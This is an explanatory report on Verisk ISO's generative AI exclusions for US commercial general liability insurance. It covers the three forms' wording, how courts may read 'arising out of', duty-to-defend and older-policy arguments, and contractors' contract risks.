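# How brokers, lawyers and policyholders responded to Verisk ISO's generative AI exclusions

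## What do the ISO exclusions say, and why did they draw a response?

Commercial general liability (CGL) insurance is the standard policy that American businesses buy against claims by outsiders, such as a customer who slips, a neighbor whose building burns, or a rival who says an advertisement defamed it. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), an arm of the data company Verisk that drafts standard wording for insurers, began filing three optional forms for this policy with state regulators. An insurer that adds one of them stops covering certain injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, meaning systems that produce new content, such as chatbots and image generators. The forms became available on January 1, 2026. Brokers, the insurance press and coverage lawyers (who advise and litigate on what policies cover) have written about them steadily since, mostly to warn policyholders.

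How much those warnings matter depends on what CGL insurance covered in the first place. An exclusion cannot take away cover that nobody had.

### What a general liability policy covers

A CGL policy has two liability parts. Under Coverage A, the insurer pays the damages a business owes when an accident causes bodily injury or property damage, such as when a shelf falls on a shopper or a plumber floods the apartment below. Property damage means physical injury to tangible things or the loss of their use. Coverage B covers personal and advertising injury, a fixed list of wrongs that includes defamation, wrongful eviction, publishing material that violates someone's privacy, and copying another's copyrighted work or slogan in one's own advertisement. Under both parts, the insurer also has a duty to defend, which means it must pay for the defense of a suit that contains a potentially covered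 claim, even a groundless one. This duty matters to a small business facing a weak claim because legal fees may be its only loss.

Manufacturers and builders often face claims after the product has left the shop or the crew has left the site. Insurers call this the products and completed operations risk. Coverage A of the ordinary CGL policy covers it, with its own limit. ISO also publishes a Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Part for businesses that buy this cover on its own.

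Most purely financial losses fall outside CGL coverage. If a company's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong price, or a consultant's AI-drafted forecast leads a client into a bad investment, there is no bodily injury or property damage. Those claims belong under professional liability insurance, also called errors and omissions (E&O) cover. Alana McMullin, a partner at the law firm Lathrop GPM, told Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that most AI litigation so far has concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection and securities. The same article cites a study by the broker Gallagher in which patent claims were the largest category listed, at 11.9% of AI-related cases. Standard CGL policies exclude patent infringement and do not cover securities suits, so much of this litigation would fall outside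 them even without the new exclusions.

Even commentators' examples need checking to see whether the old policy would have covered the claim. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* opens with a marketing shop that uses an AI tool to write a client's ad copy. A competitor sues over its slogan, and the shop's insurer cites the new exclusion. But ISO's standard form already excludes most advertising injury committed by advertising businesses, so the shop might have had no cover even without the new exclusion. The example would work better if the competitor sued the client, such as a furniture store that ran the advertisement as its own.

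### How ISO wording reaches a policy

ISO drafts policy forms, files them with state regulators and supplies them to insurers, who decide which to use. Verisk's *2025 Year in Review* reports roughly 2,000 filings and more than 780 new or revised policy forms that year. Participating insurers may first comment on draft wording through advisory panels. Insurers had asked for something to use for generative AI, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big "I", an association of insurance agents.

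ISO exclusions appeal to insurers because an insurer that writes its own must draft it, get it past regulators state by state, and then defend wording that no court has interpreted. Verisk's *General Liability Insurance Solutions*, a sales page, advertises filed forms in every US jurisdiction and policy language that courts have tested over 50 years. The AI forms do not yet have that court record. McMullin said in July 2026 that no bellwether case had shown how courts would read AI exclusions. *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, from the construction law firm Cohen Seglias, estimates that ISO forms underpin about 82% of US property and casualty policies, but gives no source. Whatever the exact share, an optional ISO form can appear across the market in identical words within a few renewal seasons, which no single insurer's wording could do.

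The exclusions are "optional" in the sense that the insurer chooses whether to use them. A CGL policy consists of a base form plus endorsements, which are attached pages that add to or reduce its coverage. The policy usually runs for a year and normally keeps its terms until it expires, so an insurer tends to add a new exclusion by endorsement at renewal. The form number then appears on the declarations page or the schedule of forms, where a broker can find it in minutes, as MoneyGeek points out, but an owner who reads only the premium will miss it.

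ISO announced in a circular of July 17, 2025, that it was submitting these forms as part of a multistate revision of its general liability forms, with a proposed effective date of January 1, 2026, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 7/17/2025* (2025). PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker 8/5/2025* (2025) records that ISO sent insurers final copies on August 5, along with a sample notice for telling policyholders about the changes. The January 1 date applied only to states where ISO sets one, and some insurers did not wait for it. Insurers began filing to use the forms about a month after publication, according to Mark Rosanes's report on a review of state filings, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. A filing permits an insurer to use the wording but does not show that any policy contains it.

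### The three forms

The revision that introduced the AI exclusions also offered insurers new exclusions for assault or battery and for human trafficking, which PropertyCasualty360 reprinted alongside the AI forms. PropertyCasualty360's *General Liability Endorsements* (2025) separately covers the revision's punitive damages exclusion and updated war exclusion.

CG 40 47 is the widest of the three AI forms. It excludes bodily injury or property damage "arising out of 'generative artificial intelligence'" under Coverage A, and personal and advertising injury arising out of it under Coverage B. The form also applies to products and completed operations cover, because that cover is part of Coverage A in an ordinary CGL policy.

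All three forms define generative artificial intelligence as "a machine-based learning system or model that is trained ..." and that has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition gives examples of content (text, images, audio, video, code), but the words "including but not limited to" leave the list open. Verisk told Independent Agent that it drew the definition from government sources and from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of state insurance regulators. Critics think the definition covers far more than chatbots.

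The exclusion is strikingly short compared with others in the batch. The assault or battery form specifies whose conduct counts ("committed by anyone") and then lists related failings such as negligent hiring and supervision. The AI form does neither. It does not mention *use* of AI or say whether the AI must be the policyholder's own or could be a supplier's. It also has no carve-back, which is wording that would restore part of the cover, for example where AI played only an incidental role.

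Some summaries add words to the exclusions. *What construction companies should know*, an alert from the broker Gallagher to its construction clients, describes CG 40 47 as excluding injury "arising out of, or attributable to," generative AI. PropertyCasualty360's transcription of the form has only "arising out of", as do the published texts of the other two forms. The difference may be small, since many courts already read "arising out of" loosely, but a policyholder disputing a denied claim should start from the form's actual wording.

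**CG 40 48** makes the same change to Coverage B alone. The operative text, in ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), fits on one page. A business with this endorsement loses cover for, say, a defamation claim over an AI-written press release, but keeps it if an AI-drafted instruction causes an injury.

**CG 35 08**, also titled ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), modifies only the separate Products/Completed Operations Liability Coverage Part. Rosanes misdescribes it as the form that removes the completed operations cover a contractor relies on after a job closes. A contractor with an ordinary CGL policy would lose that cover for AI-related injury through CG 40 47, and an insurer would have no reason to attach CG 35 08 to that policy. MoneyGeek's summary also misdescribes CG 35 08, limiting it to generative AI "in a product" when the text contains no such limit.

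Rosanes also counts six ISO forms published in July 2025 but names only these three. The other three are most likely counterparts for umbrella and excess policies, which pay once a claim has used up the limits of the CGL policy beneath. ISO issued a parallel set of umbrella endorsements on the same August day as the final general liability forms, with the same January 2026 edition date. Verisk also lists generative AI among the subjects of endorsements filed in several lines of business in 2025. PropertyCasualty360's *ISO New and Revised Multistate Optional Commercial Liability Umbrella and Excess Endorsements* (2019) describes how ISO brought out matching umbrella versions when it introduced exclusions for risks such as marijuana and drones. The other three forms cannot be versions for businessowners policies, the package that many small firms buy, because Verisk was still planning to file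 those in the second half of 2026.

### Silent AI and the cyber precedent

Until these forms appeared, the standard CGL policy did not mention generative AI. If a chatbot's bad advice led to an injury, the policy's general coverage for bodily injury could apply because no exclusion ruled it out. Coverage lawyers use the term "silent AI" for risk that a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes. Other types of insurance also left AI risk unaddressed. The law firm Fenwick gives the examples of cyber insurance covering a data breach that involved an AI system, and technology E&O insurance covering a software failure.

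Insurers dislike policies that are silent about AI because they may be covering a risk they never priced. Alan Lyons, in *Arising Out of AI?* (2026), adds that AI can turn one mistake into thousands. His example is a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that passes an entire defective run before anyone checks. The example illustrates the underwriting problem fairly, but a system that only accepts or rejects parts may not be *generative* AI, and the ISO forms might not apply to it. Insurers were also worried about generative AI specifically. In a Verisk survey from the end of 2024, reported by Reinsurance News, most responding insurers expected it to produce product liability claims within one to two years.

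Lyons and others compare this with "silent cyber". Lyons says that about twenty years ago, insurers found they were paying for hacking and data-breach losses that nobody had anticipated under ordinary property and liability policies. They added cyber exclusions, and a market in separate cyber policies developed. Lyons and the others think AI is following the same path more quickly.

The comparison is weak on replacement cover. When ISO dealt with cyber risk in CGL policies, businesses could already buy standalone cyber insurance. Rosanes reports a review that found no equivalent for contractors who lose AI cover, at least among admitted products, which come from state-licensed insurers and use forms the state regulates. That finding comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace with its own interest in contractors' business, and it concerns one trade. Some specialist AI policies exist.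 Testudo, a firm set up to sell them through the Lloyd's market in London, designed one that covers bodily injury and property damage as well as financial loss.

Not everyone agrees that policies covered generative AI if they didn't mention it. PropertyCasualty360's analysis says that ISO's general liability program was never written with this exposure in mind, but also that attaching one of the exclusions will generally reduce coverage.

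### Berkley's absolute exclusion

Articles on the ISO forms often also describe a much wider exclusion from the insurer W.R. Berkley. Berkley wrote this "absolute" AI exclusion for E&O, directors' and officers' (D&O) and fiduciary liability insurance. D&O insurance applies when someone sues a company's leaders over how they ran it, and fiduciary liability insurance protects the people who manage employee benefit plans. Because these are not the policies the ISO forms modify, the Berkley exclusion does not reduce Coverage A or Coverage B.

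The wording is broader at nearly every point. Crawford (2026), in *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies*, quotes it as barring claims "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" anyone's use, deployment or development of AI. The definition of AI extends beyond generative systems. As quoted in Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), it includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and those outputs may be predictions, recommendations or decisions, so software that scores loan applicants would qualify. According to Insurance Journal, the exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI, and to claims about the company's own AI policies and procedures.

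Other insurers have written their own versions. Policyholder Pulse, a blog by the law firm Pillsbury, cites a Hamilton Insurance Group exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, which names ChatGPT and Midjourney among its examples. A quotation from Berkley or Hamilton therefore doesn't show what an ISO form excludes. However, a firm with CG 40 47 on its CGL policy and Berkley's exclusion on its E&O policy could have no cover under either for an AI error, whether the error injures someone or only causes financial loss.

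### Who responded

Law firms that represent policyholders, including Pillsbury and Jones Day, have written much of the detailed commentary. They earn fees when clients contest denied claims. Their position is also slightly awkward, because a broad reading of the exclusion makes a client alert more effective, but in court the same firms would have to argue for a narrow one.

Brokers such as Gallagher and Marsh are paid to place policies, and a client who discovers a gap after a loss may well blame the broker for not mentioning it, so brokers have reason to warn early and widely. Sellers of AI insurance have the most obvious interest, because they would benefit if other insurers adopted the ISO exclusions. The co-founder of one such seller, Testudo, predicted that nearly every insurer would adopt them at once.

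Verisk earns its money from insurers. Its vice president of liability, Joe Lam, helped write the forms and has defended them in the trade press. Individual insurers have been more guarded. In remarks that MoneyGeek repeats, Kara Higginbotham of Zurich North America said only that many carriers were weighing the benefits and risks of broad changes to their policy wording. Insurance Journal could not reach Berkley for comment. Small businesses appear in these sources mostly as hypothetical examples.

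## How much could the wording exclude, and would courts read it that far?

Two phrases determine how much coverage the ISO exclusions remove. The definition of generative artificial intelligence includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", and the exclusions apply to injury "arising out of" such a system. Commentators who warn policyholders tend to read both phrases as broadly as the words allow, but a court may read them more narrowly. Courts have disagreed about "arising out of" in insurance policies for decades, and none appears to have interpreted ISO's definition.

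### What counts as generative AI?

Chatbots and image generators clearly fit the definition. The word "responses" could extend it much further, since almost any model trained on data responds to its input. On a literal reading, a spam filter that labels an email and a fraud detector that scores a payment both create responses, though few people would call either of them generative. Cohen Seglias warns that CG 40 47 may be broad enough to bar claims involving "any aspect of AI". The newsletter writer insuranceintel, in *ISO Makes AI Excludable*, thinks the breadth is deliberate.

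The literal reading makes the word "generative" pointless. ISO's examples (text, images, audio, video, code) are all things a person might otherwise have written, drawn or recorded, so a "response" arguably has to be something of that kind. An insurer would reply that the list is open-ended.

The word "ability" may matter more in practice. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever it was doing when the injury happened. Suppose a warehouse uses a general-purpose model only to flag cracked pallets. The model can also write text, so it still has the ability to create content. An insurer could apply the exclusion there without reading "responses" broadly.

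Verisk's explanation favors a narrower reading. For *AI definitions a challenge for liability insurers' exclusions*, an October 2025 article in the trade publication The Insurer, Henry Gale asked Joe Lam of Verisk why the forms address only generative AI. Lam said that businesses had used AI for decades and that several customers had told Verisk generative AI "tends to present unique risks". A policyholder could cite this as evidence that the drafters did not mean the exclusions to apply to older predictive software. But courts often consider such evidence only after they find the wording ambiguous, and Lam was speaking for Verisk, not for the insurer that issued the policy.

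Gale could not find any existing definition that closely resembled ISO's, although Verisk's filing described the definition as "generally based on" its government and regulatory sources. The British government's *Guidance to civil servants on use of generative AI* (2024) lists the same five kinds of output as ISO but does not mention "responses". California Government Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) requires "derived synthetic content", which would leave out a fraud score. However, Alabama OIT's *Alabama Generative AI Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), from the state's information technology office, counts systems that deliver "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" as generative AI. Because official definitions differ this much, Verisk's reference to government sources does not settle what "responses" means.

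Other insurers' definitions have problems too. Berkley adapted its definition of AI from the OECD's, and Gale thinks even a statistical model might satisfy it. Cincinnati Financial started from the same text but added "in order to generate derived synthetic content", which seems to limit the definition to generative AI even though the term being defined is "artificial intelligence". Frederick Mutual defined AI as "anything that uses artificial intelligence", which is circular. ISO's definition is at least coherent, and on most readings it is narrower than Berkley's, but Cincinnati's is clearer that the system has to produce synthetic content.

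Critics also complain that the ISO wording does not separate a firm's own tools from a vendor's. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* warns that the exclusions could apply whether a company built the tool or got it from someone else, and Gallagher includes AI that consultants use. The text supports them because it does not limit whose use of generative AI is excluded. Some insurers exclude only use "by the insured". *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026), from Haynes Boone, a firm that represents policyholders, quotes one such clause. Taken literally, ISO's wording would apply if a customer asked a chatbot how to set up a ladder, followed bad advice, fell, and sued the ladder's manufacturer.

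An insurer would struggle to defend that result, but the manufacturer would have to argue for a limit that the exclusion doesn't state. The manufacturer's best evidence might be the words "committed by anyone" in the assault or battery exclusion that PropertyCasualty360 reprints, which show that ISO knew how to include outsiders expressly. Where the policyholder uses a vendor's tool, an insurer can reply that such a limit would let a company keep its cover by renting its AI instead of building it.

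### How loose a connection is enough?

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* points out that coverage usually depends on the kind of claim, whatever technology was involved. Under the ISO exclusions, the technology matters too. Shumaker's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a law firm's client alert, explains that under the phrase "arising out of", an insurer may not have to show that AI was the only cause of the loss. How strong the connection to AI must be depends on the state.

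There is still no known ruling on the ISO forms, and Lyons, writing in December 2026, described the coverage fights as "coming". A court has nothing to decide until an insurer has attached the form at renewal, someone has suffered an injury and sued, and the insurer has refused to pay. McMullin, who noted in July that there was no bellwether case, told Insurance Journal that the first litigation over AI exclusions was likely to involve D&O and E&O policies. A ruling in such a case could show how courts apply "arising out of" to AI, but it would not interpret ISO's definition. For now, the best guide is how courts have read that phrase in older exclusions.

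*Arising Out Of*, from the insurance reference publisher IRMI, reports that most jurisdictions read "arising out of" to require only a broad causal connection. Some require something similar to proximate cause, meaning a cause direct enough for the law to assign liability. New York courts have called the phrase unambiguous in exclusions and read it to include anything "incident to, or having connection with" the excluded subject.

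The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in a case that began when several cities sued the gun manufacturer Taurus over the cost of gun violence. Taurus's CGL policies excluded injuries away from its premises "arising out of your product", but the company argued that the suits were about its business practices, such as negligent marketing and false advertising. Justice Cantero (2005), in *Taurus Holdings, Inc. v. United States Fidelity and Guaranty Company*, wrote that "arising out of" is broader than "caused by" and that the exclusion applied to all of the alleged conduct. A consumer group had asked the court to find the phrase ambiguous, according to United Policyholders' *Taurus Holdings, Inc. vs. United States Fidelity & Guaranty* (2003), but the court declined. By the same logic, a claim that a company's staff negligently failed to check a chatbot's safety advice would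 arise out of generative AI.

Even the broad reading has limits. Cantero required "some level of causation greater than coincidence" and discussed an earlier case in which two motorists fought after a crash. The Florida court had held that the injuries from the fight did not arise out of the driving, which had merely created "an atmosphere of hostility". A shop could make the same argument if a customer angered by a chatbot's rude reply came to the counter and got into a scuffle.

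Policyholders have a more useful precedent in another case that Cantero discussed. A supplier delivered weedkiller to a tobacco farmer who had ordered insecticide, and the farmer sprayed it and lost the crop. A Florida appeals court refused to apply an exclusion for the supplier's products, because the damage came from an employee's mistake and the weedkiller was only the "incidental instrumentality". A manufacturer could make the same argument if a worker packed a correct, chatbot-written safety sheet in the wrong box. However, Cantero called the circumstances of that case substantially different from those of the gun suits and noted that several Florida courts had distinguished it on its unusual facts.

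South Carolina is among the minority of states that read "arising out of" narrowly in an exclusion. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mut. Ins. Co.* (1993), a man who collided with a Charleston police car had sued the city for failing to train its officers, and the city's general liability policy excluded injuries "arising out of" the use of automobiles. Chief Justice Harwell held that in such an exclusion the phrase means only "caused by". The city still lost, because the poor training was connected to the injury only through the officer's driving. So even under this narrower reading, a policyholder may not be covered when the AI's mistake is what hurt someone.

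### Do courts have to read exclusions narrowly?

*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, from the law firm Pillsbury's Policyholder Pulse, makes the fullest case for policyholders. It discusses the ISO forms and Berkley's wording together, though some of its arguments apply better to one than to the other.

In a section on "absolute" exclusions, Pillsbury argues that courts interpret exclusions narrowly and against the insurer. The insurers' best answer is the Taurus case, in which Cantero wrote that a provision "must actually be ambiguous" before a court construes it in favor of coverage. A policyholder in Florida or New York will therefore gain little by calling "arising out of" ambiguous.

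ISO's definition is more open to this argument than Berkley's, which expressly includes predictions, recommendations and decisions. ISO's "responses" could mean any output or only something like a written answer, and if a court finds both readings reasonable, it should choose the one that preserves coverage. The argument may therefore work better against the ISO forms than against the exclusions Pillsbury had in mind, at least for software that does not obviously generate anything. It will not help a company whose chatbot wrote the offending words.

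Courts still apply the rule. In February 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts found that no reasonable policyholder would read an exclusion unrelated to AI broadly enough to apply to a copyright claim. According to Mondaq's *Judge Applies Well Established Rules of Policy Interpretation*, the insurer had to defend the suit and pay the policyholder's legal fees in the coverage dispute.

### A suit with two allegations

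Pillsbury also argues that if any claim in a suit is potentially covered, the insurer generally has to defend the whole suit. This could help a policyholder whose policy includes CG 40 47.

A mattress store has a CGL policy with the endorsement attached, and a rival sues it for disparagement. The rival alleges that the store ran an advertisement written by a chatbot that falsely said the rival's mattresses contained a banned chemical. It also alleges that a store salesperson told shoppers the rival was selling used mattresses as new. Without the endorsement, Coverage B could apply to both allegations.

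The exclusion almost certainly applies to the advertisement, because the chatbot wrote the false statement. The salesperson's remark did not involve AI, so that allegation is potentially covered, and the insurer would generally have to defend the entire suit. If the rival won on both claims, the insurer would pay the damages for the remark and the store would pay the rest.

The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this rule to an "arising out of" exclusion in August 2026. A student's family had sued a security firm over bullying on a school trip that escalated to an attempted sexual assault. The firm's professional liability policy excluded claims arising out of sexual misconduct, and a lower court had treated all the bullying as connected to the assault. *Insoft v. Hiscox Insurance Co., Inc* (2026) reversed that decision, even under Florida's broad reading of that phrase. The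 complaint could also be read as describing non-sexual bullying with a separate cause, and the lower court should have accepted that reading because it favored coverage. The opinion is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

The mattress store's insurer would do best to argue that the two allegations are connected. If the salesperson was repeating the advertisement or reading from a chatbot's script, the remark is also connected with generative AI. The rival could not bring its claim within the store's cover by adding new legal theories about the same advertisement, because courts look at the facts behind a claim rather than its label. The law firm Wiley's *Contractual Liability Exclusion Bars Coverage for Negligence Claim* reports a 2015 Eleventh Circuit ruling that denied coverage for a negligence claim because it arose out of excluded contractual liability. Law360's *Meta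 Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend* describes a February 2026 Delaware ruling that likewise focused on Meta's deliberate design choices rather than the negligence label on claims against the company.

The store might have a simpler argument if the rival's complaint never mentions AI. The rival may not know that a chatbot wrote the advertisement. The Eleventh Circuit explained that in Florida, only the complaint's allegations determine whether an insurer must defend a suit. An insurer there might have to defend the store even if the advertisement were the only allegation, and raise the exclusion later, in the dispute over who pays the damages. Some other states let insurers consider facts outside the complaint.

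Pillsbury made this argument about absolute exclusions too, but it fits the ISO wording better. CG 40 47 excludes particular injuries. Berkley's exclusion, as reprinted in the National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*, removes payment for "Loss on account of any Claim" arising out of AI, which gives an insurer more reason to treat the claim as a whole. The ISO forms also lack the words "in part", which the Eleventh Circuit said excluded all of the claims in a related case over the same school trip. In that case, another insurer's policy excluded suits arising "in whole or in part" from sexual misconduct.

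### Could the exclusion swallow the policy?

If nearly everything a business does involves some AI, a broad enough AI exclusion removes nearly everything the policy covers. Pillsbury's Policyholder Pulse argues that courts will not read an exclusion so broadly that it "swallows" the coverage, because this would make the coverage illusory and defeat the customer's reasonable expectations. Pillsbury is discussing AI exclusions in general and thinks the argument is strongest for technology companies.

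The argument is currently weak for most policyholders with an ISO exclusion. An insurer would point out that a restaurant with CG 40 47 still has cover when a customer slips on a wet floor or a kitchen fire spreads next door, which is a large part of what it paid for. Insurers can also cite the Taurus case to show that an exclusion can be valid even if it removes a company's most serious risk. The court in that case enforced an exclusion that left a gun manufacturer without cover for injuries from its guns once they had left its premises.

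The argument is stronger for a company that sells AI products and buys the separate products and completed operations policy with CG 35 08 attached. Almost any injury from its products could arise out of generative AI, so the exclusion might leave very little covered. Even then, a court could read the exclusion more narrowly instead of striking it out. The argument should also get stronger over time, as Policyholder Pulse expects, because AI will be involved in more of what ordinary businesses do.

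### Can an older policy still pay?

Most of Pillsbury's arguments concern how to read an exclusion, but a policyholder can also look for a policy that doesn't have one. Many CGL policies are "occurrence-based", which means they cover injury that happens during the policy period even if the lawsuit comes years later. If an AI-written advertisement defamed someone in 2024, the 2024 policy may apply, and a form added in 2026 does not change that policy. Pillsbury made this argument about general liability policies, so it applies directly to the ISO forms.

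Pillsbury goes further and suggests that the new exclusion is evidence of what the old policy covered, because an insurer would not need to exclude something that was never covered. Lathrop GPM draws the same inference. Insurers would answer that they were only clarifying what they already intended, and PropertyCasualty360 describes the forms as tools "to clarify this intent". But the same analysis concedes that attaching one of the forms generally reduces coverage, and a policyholder's lawyer would quote that concession.

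Older policies help less with injuries that have not happened yet. Suppose a toy manufacturer printed AI-written assembly instructions in 2025, and a child is hurt following them in 2027. Under an occurrence-based policy, the date of the injury determines which year's policy applies, so the manufacturer would have to rely on its 2027 policy, which contains the exclusion. "Claims-made" policies apply according to when someone makes the claim, so companies that have them may get no help from earlier years' policies, even for old injuries. The ISO exclusions for CGL policies work with both types, according to Independent Agent.

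### What lawyers ask insurers to change

Because the outcome in court is uncertain, policyholders' lawyers advise changing the wording before the policy starts, preferably by having the insurer remove the exclusion. If the insurer won't, Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* suggests deleting vague phrases such as "arising out of" and clearly defining "generative AI" and "use". It also recommends exceptions for incidental use of AI and for traditional risks such as negligence, bodily injury and property damage. Shumaker would add exceptions for ordinary business operations and for AI "used merely as a tool", and would preserve cover for defense costs and for losses only partly caused by AI.

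These requests differ a lot in how much the insurer would have to concede. Replacing "arising out of" with "caused by" would give a company in Florida roughly the rule that South Carolina's courts already apply. That would help but wouldn't guarantee coverage, as Charleston found. A carve-back for incidental use would help with the most far-fetched denials, though the parties would need to agree on what "incidental" means. Restoring all bodily injury and property damage would cancel the Coverage A half of CG 40 47, so an insurer that wanted that half is unlikely to agree.

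A company's bargaining power also matters. Dubose and Van Houten say that whether a request succeeds can depend on the company's and its broker's relationships with the underwriters, how important the customer is to the insurer, and how aggressive the request is. A large manufacturer may get wording written specially for its policy, called a manuscript endorsement, but a small shop probably won't. The shop could still ask its broker whether the insurer would accept CG 40 48 in place of CG 40 47. That change would leave its cover for bodily injury and property damage intact and require no new drafting.

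## Do the forms clarify coverage or take it away from ordinary businesses?

Brokers mainly complain that CG 40 47 could leave a business without cover for the kind of accident it has always insured, because someone used a chatbot or drafting tool along the way. Supporters reply that a written exclusion is better than a dispute over coverage after an accident. How much a business loses depends on whether its old policy would have paid and whether it can buy the missing cover elsewhere.

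### The drawing that everyone approved

Gallagher gives its construction clients the example of a shop drawing, a detailed drawing that shows a crew how to make and install a component. It warns that if an error in an AI-assisted drawing contributes to a structural failure or an injury, the insurer may argue that the loss arises out of generative AI, even if project staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

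Suppose the component is a steel canopy over a shop entrance, and the software specified bolts that were too small. A year after the contractor finishes, the canopy falls on a shopper, who sues the contractor for negligence. Under Coverage A of an ordinary CGL policy, the insurer would pay for the contractor's defense and any damages. With CG 40 47 attached, the insurer can refuse to pay for either. It would say that the crew followed the drawing and installed the bolts the software chose, and that the canopy fell because those bolts were too small.

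The contractor could answer that its own engineer's careless review caused the accident. In a state whose courts read "arising out of" as broadly as Florida's do, this argument would probably fail. The contractor would have a stronger case if the crew had also left out half the bolts, because that mistake could have brought the canopy down even without the software.

Gallagher recommends setting rules for human review of AI output. Review may catch the wrong bolt size, but if it doesn't, the loss is still excluded, because the exclusion has no exception for output that a person has checked.

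The old policy might not have paid for the canopy either. *Debunking Generative AI myth #3*, an undated article by the broker Marsh, says some general liability policies exclude injury arising out of a "professional service", often without defining the term. An insurer could argue that choosing the bolts was engineering, and therefore a professional service, and refuse the claim whether a person or a program chose them. A contractor whose policy already has that exclusion loses less coverage to CG 40 47 than Gallagher's example suggests.

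Cohen Seglias adds three more possible sources of trouble: a flawed structural calculation, an invented building specification and a faulty project schedule. The first two could hurt someone. A faulty schedule mostly causes delay, and a CGL policy doesn't cover delay alone, but a schedule that sends two crews into the same space could cause an accident.

Contractors' most common uses of AI are also less dangerous than shop drawings. Rosanes cites a survey of more than 1,000 commercial contracting leaders by the software company ServiceTitan. In it, 38% reported a measurable business impact from AI, up from 17% in 2025. The leading uses were cost estimating (24%) and bid management (22%). A contractor that bids too low because of a bad estimate loses its own money, and CGL insurance never covered such losses.

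Rosanes suggests that the exclusion could apply to a later claim on a project if AI was used for one estimate. Matt Levin of Trades Coverage, the insurance marketplace, is more careful, saying that the AI work has to contribute to the claim. The exclusion could apply if the estimate left out some of the bracing and the crew built without it, but it shouldn't apply if a visitor trips over a hose on the same site.

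### A contractor can break its contract without knowing

Project owners' contracts usually require contractors to carry CGL insurance. Gallagher says most of these contracts don't mention AI and rest on old assumptions about what a CGL policy covers. A contractor whose insurer adds CG 40 47 at renewal may therefore breach its contract and find out only after a loss. Gallagher thinks the problem is most serious on public projects, on large or multi-phase programs, and under contracts with strict insurance terms. It could also affect whether a contractor qualifies to bid.

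Whether the contractor is in breach depends on what the contract requires. If it requires only a CGL policy with a $2 million limit, a policy with CG 40 47 satisfies it. If it requires coverage at least as broad as ISO's standard form, the same policy probably doesn't, because the endorsement removes some of that coverage. CG 40 47 is also an ISO form, but that is a weak defense when the contract requires the breadth of the base form. Both sides may miss the problem at the start, because owners often check only a certificate of insurance, which shows the limits and dates but usually not every exclusion.

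After the canopy falls, the shopper may also sue the shop's owner. Owners often require the contractor to add them to the contractor's policy as an "additional insured", so that the contractor's insurer will defend them. CG 40 47 would apply to the owner's claim on that policy too. The owner could then sue the contractor for failing to buy the insurance it promised, and CGL policies generally don't cover such a claim. The contractor might have to pay the shopper's damages and the owner's legal bills itself.

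A general contractor that relies on a subcontractor's policy may likewise have less protection than it thinks if that policy contains CG 40 47. Gallagher suggests reviewing owner contracts for assumptions about coverage and considering subcontract terms that address AI exclusions. An owner could also agree in writing to accept the endorsement, which would deal with the breach but leave the shopper's injury uninsured.

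### Workplace accidents and everyday tools

The law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI have given a similar warning about workplace safety. Rosanes (2026) describes their white paper in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* and notes that Haven sells an AI-assisted platform for investigating incidents. Employers use such tools to work out why an accident happened and what to change. If the AI's output contributes to a worker's injury, the insurer could invoke CG 40 47.

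For example, a forklift hits a rack in a warehouse. The software attributes the crash to driver error and recommends retraining, but the cause was a worn brake. A month later the brake fails again and the forklift hits someone. If the victim is one of the warehouse's employees, CG 40 47 changes little, because a standard CGL policy already excludes most injuries to employees, which workers' compensation insurance covers. If the victim is a delivery driver from another company, the CGL policy would ordinarily apply, and the endorsement could remove that coverage.

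The warehouse has a better argument for coverage than the canopy contractor, because the brake was worn before anyone consulted the software about it. The insurer would reply that the warehouse left the brake unrepaired because of the software's output.

Brokers also warn businesses whose work is less dangerous than construction or warehousing. OneDigital's *Your Business Uses AI. Does Your Insurance Know That?*, an undated client article, lists customer chatbots, tools that write emails and software that helps with scheduling or estimates. Its main example is a chatbot that promised a customer something the company had never approved. A broken promise normally causes only financial loss, which is outside CGL cover anyway, so the example doesn't illustrate well what the ISO forms take away. An email tool that invents an accusation against a competitor would be a better example, since defamation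 falls under Coverage B.

### The case for the forms

Joe Lam of Verisk defended the exclusions to Insurance Journal in July 2026. Lam said an insurer has to be willing to accept a risk in exchange for the premium it collects. Lam said that without exclusions to give them some stability, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk".

This makes sense for some businesses. Suppose a toy company puts a chatbot inside a doll. An underwriter who can't estimate how often the doll will give a child dangerous advice might decline to insure the company at all. With CG 40 47, the underwriter can still cover the company if a child chokes on the doll's button or a visitor trips in the showroom, which is better for the company than having no policy.

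The argument makes less sense for a restaurant that uses a chatbot to write its menus, since an underwriter is unlikely to turn the restaurant away over that. Lam gave no example of a business that would have gone uninsured without the forms. A policy that covers less should also cost less, but Lam did not mention a discount for businesses that get the exclusion.

Others defend explicit wording because a policy's silence about AI can hurt both sides. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology*, a law firm's client article, explains that a business may assume it has cover for an AI-related loss and then find that the insurer disagrees. The business may also assume it has no cover and never make a claim it was entitled to make. An exclusion helps with the first mistake but could make the second more common. A small shop owner who sees "generative artificial intelligence" on an endorsement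 may not report a claim that the insurer would have had to defend.

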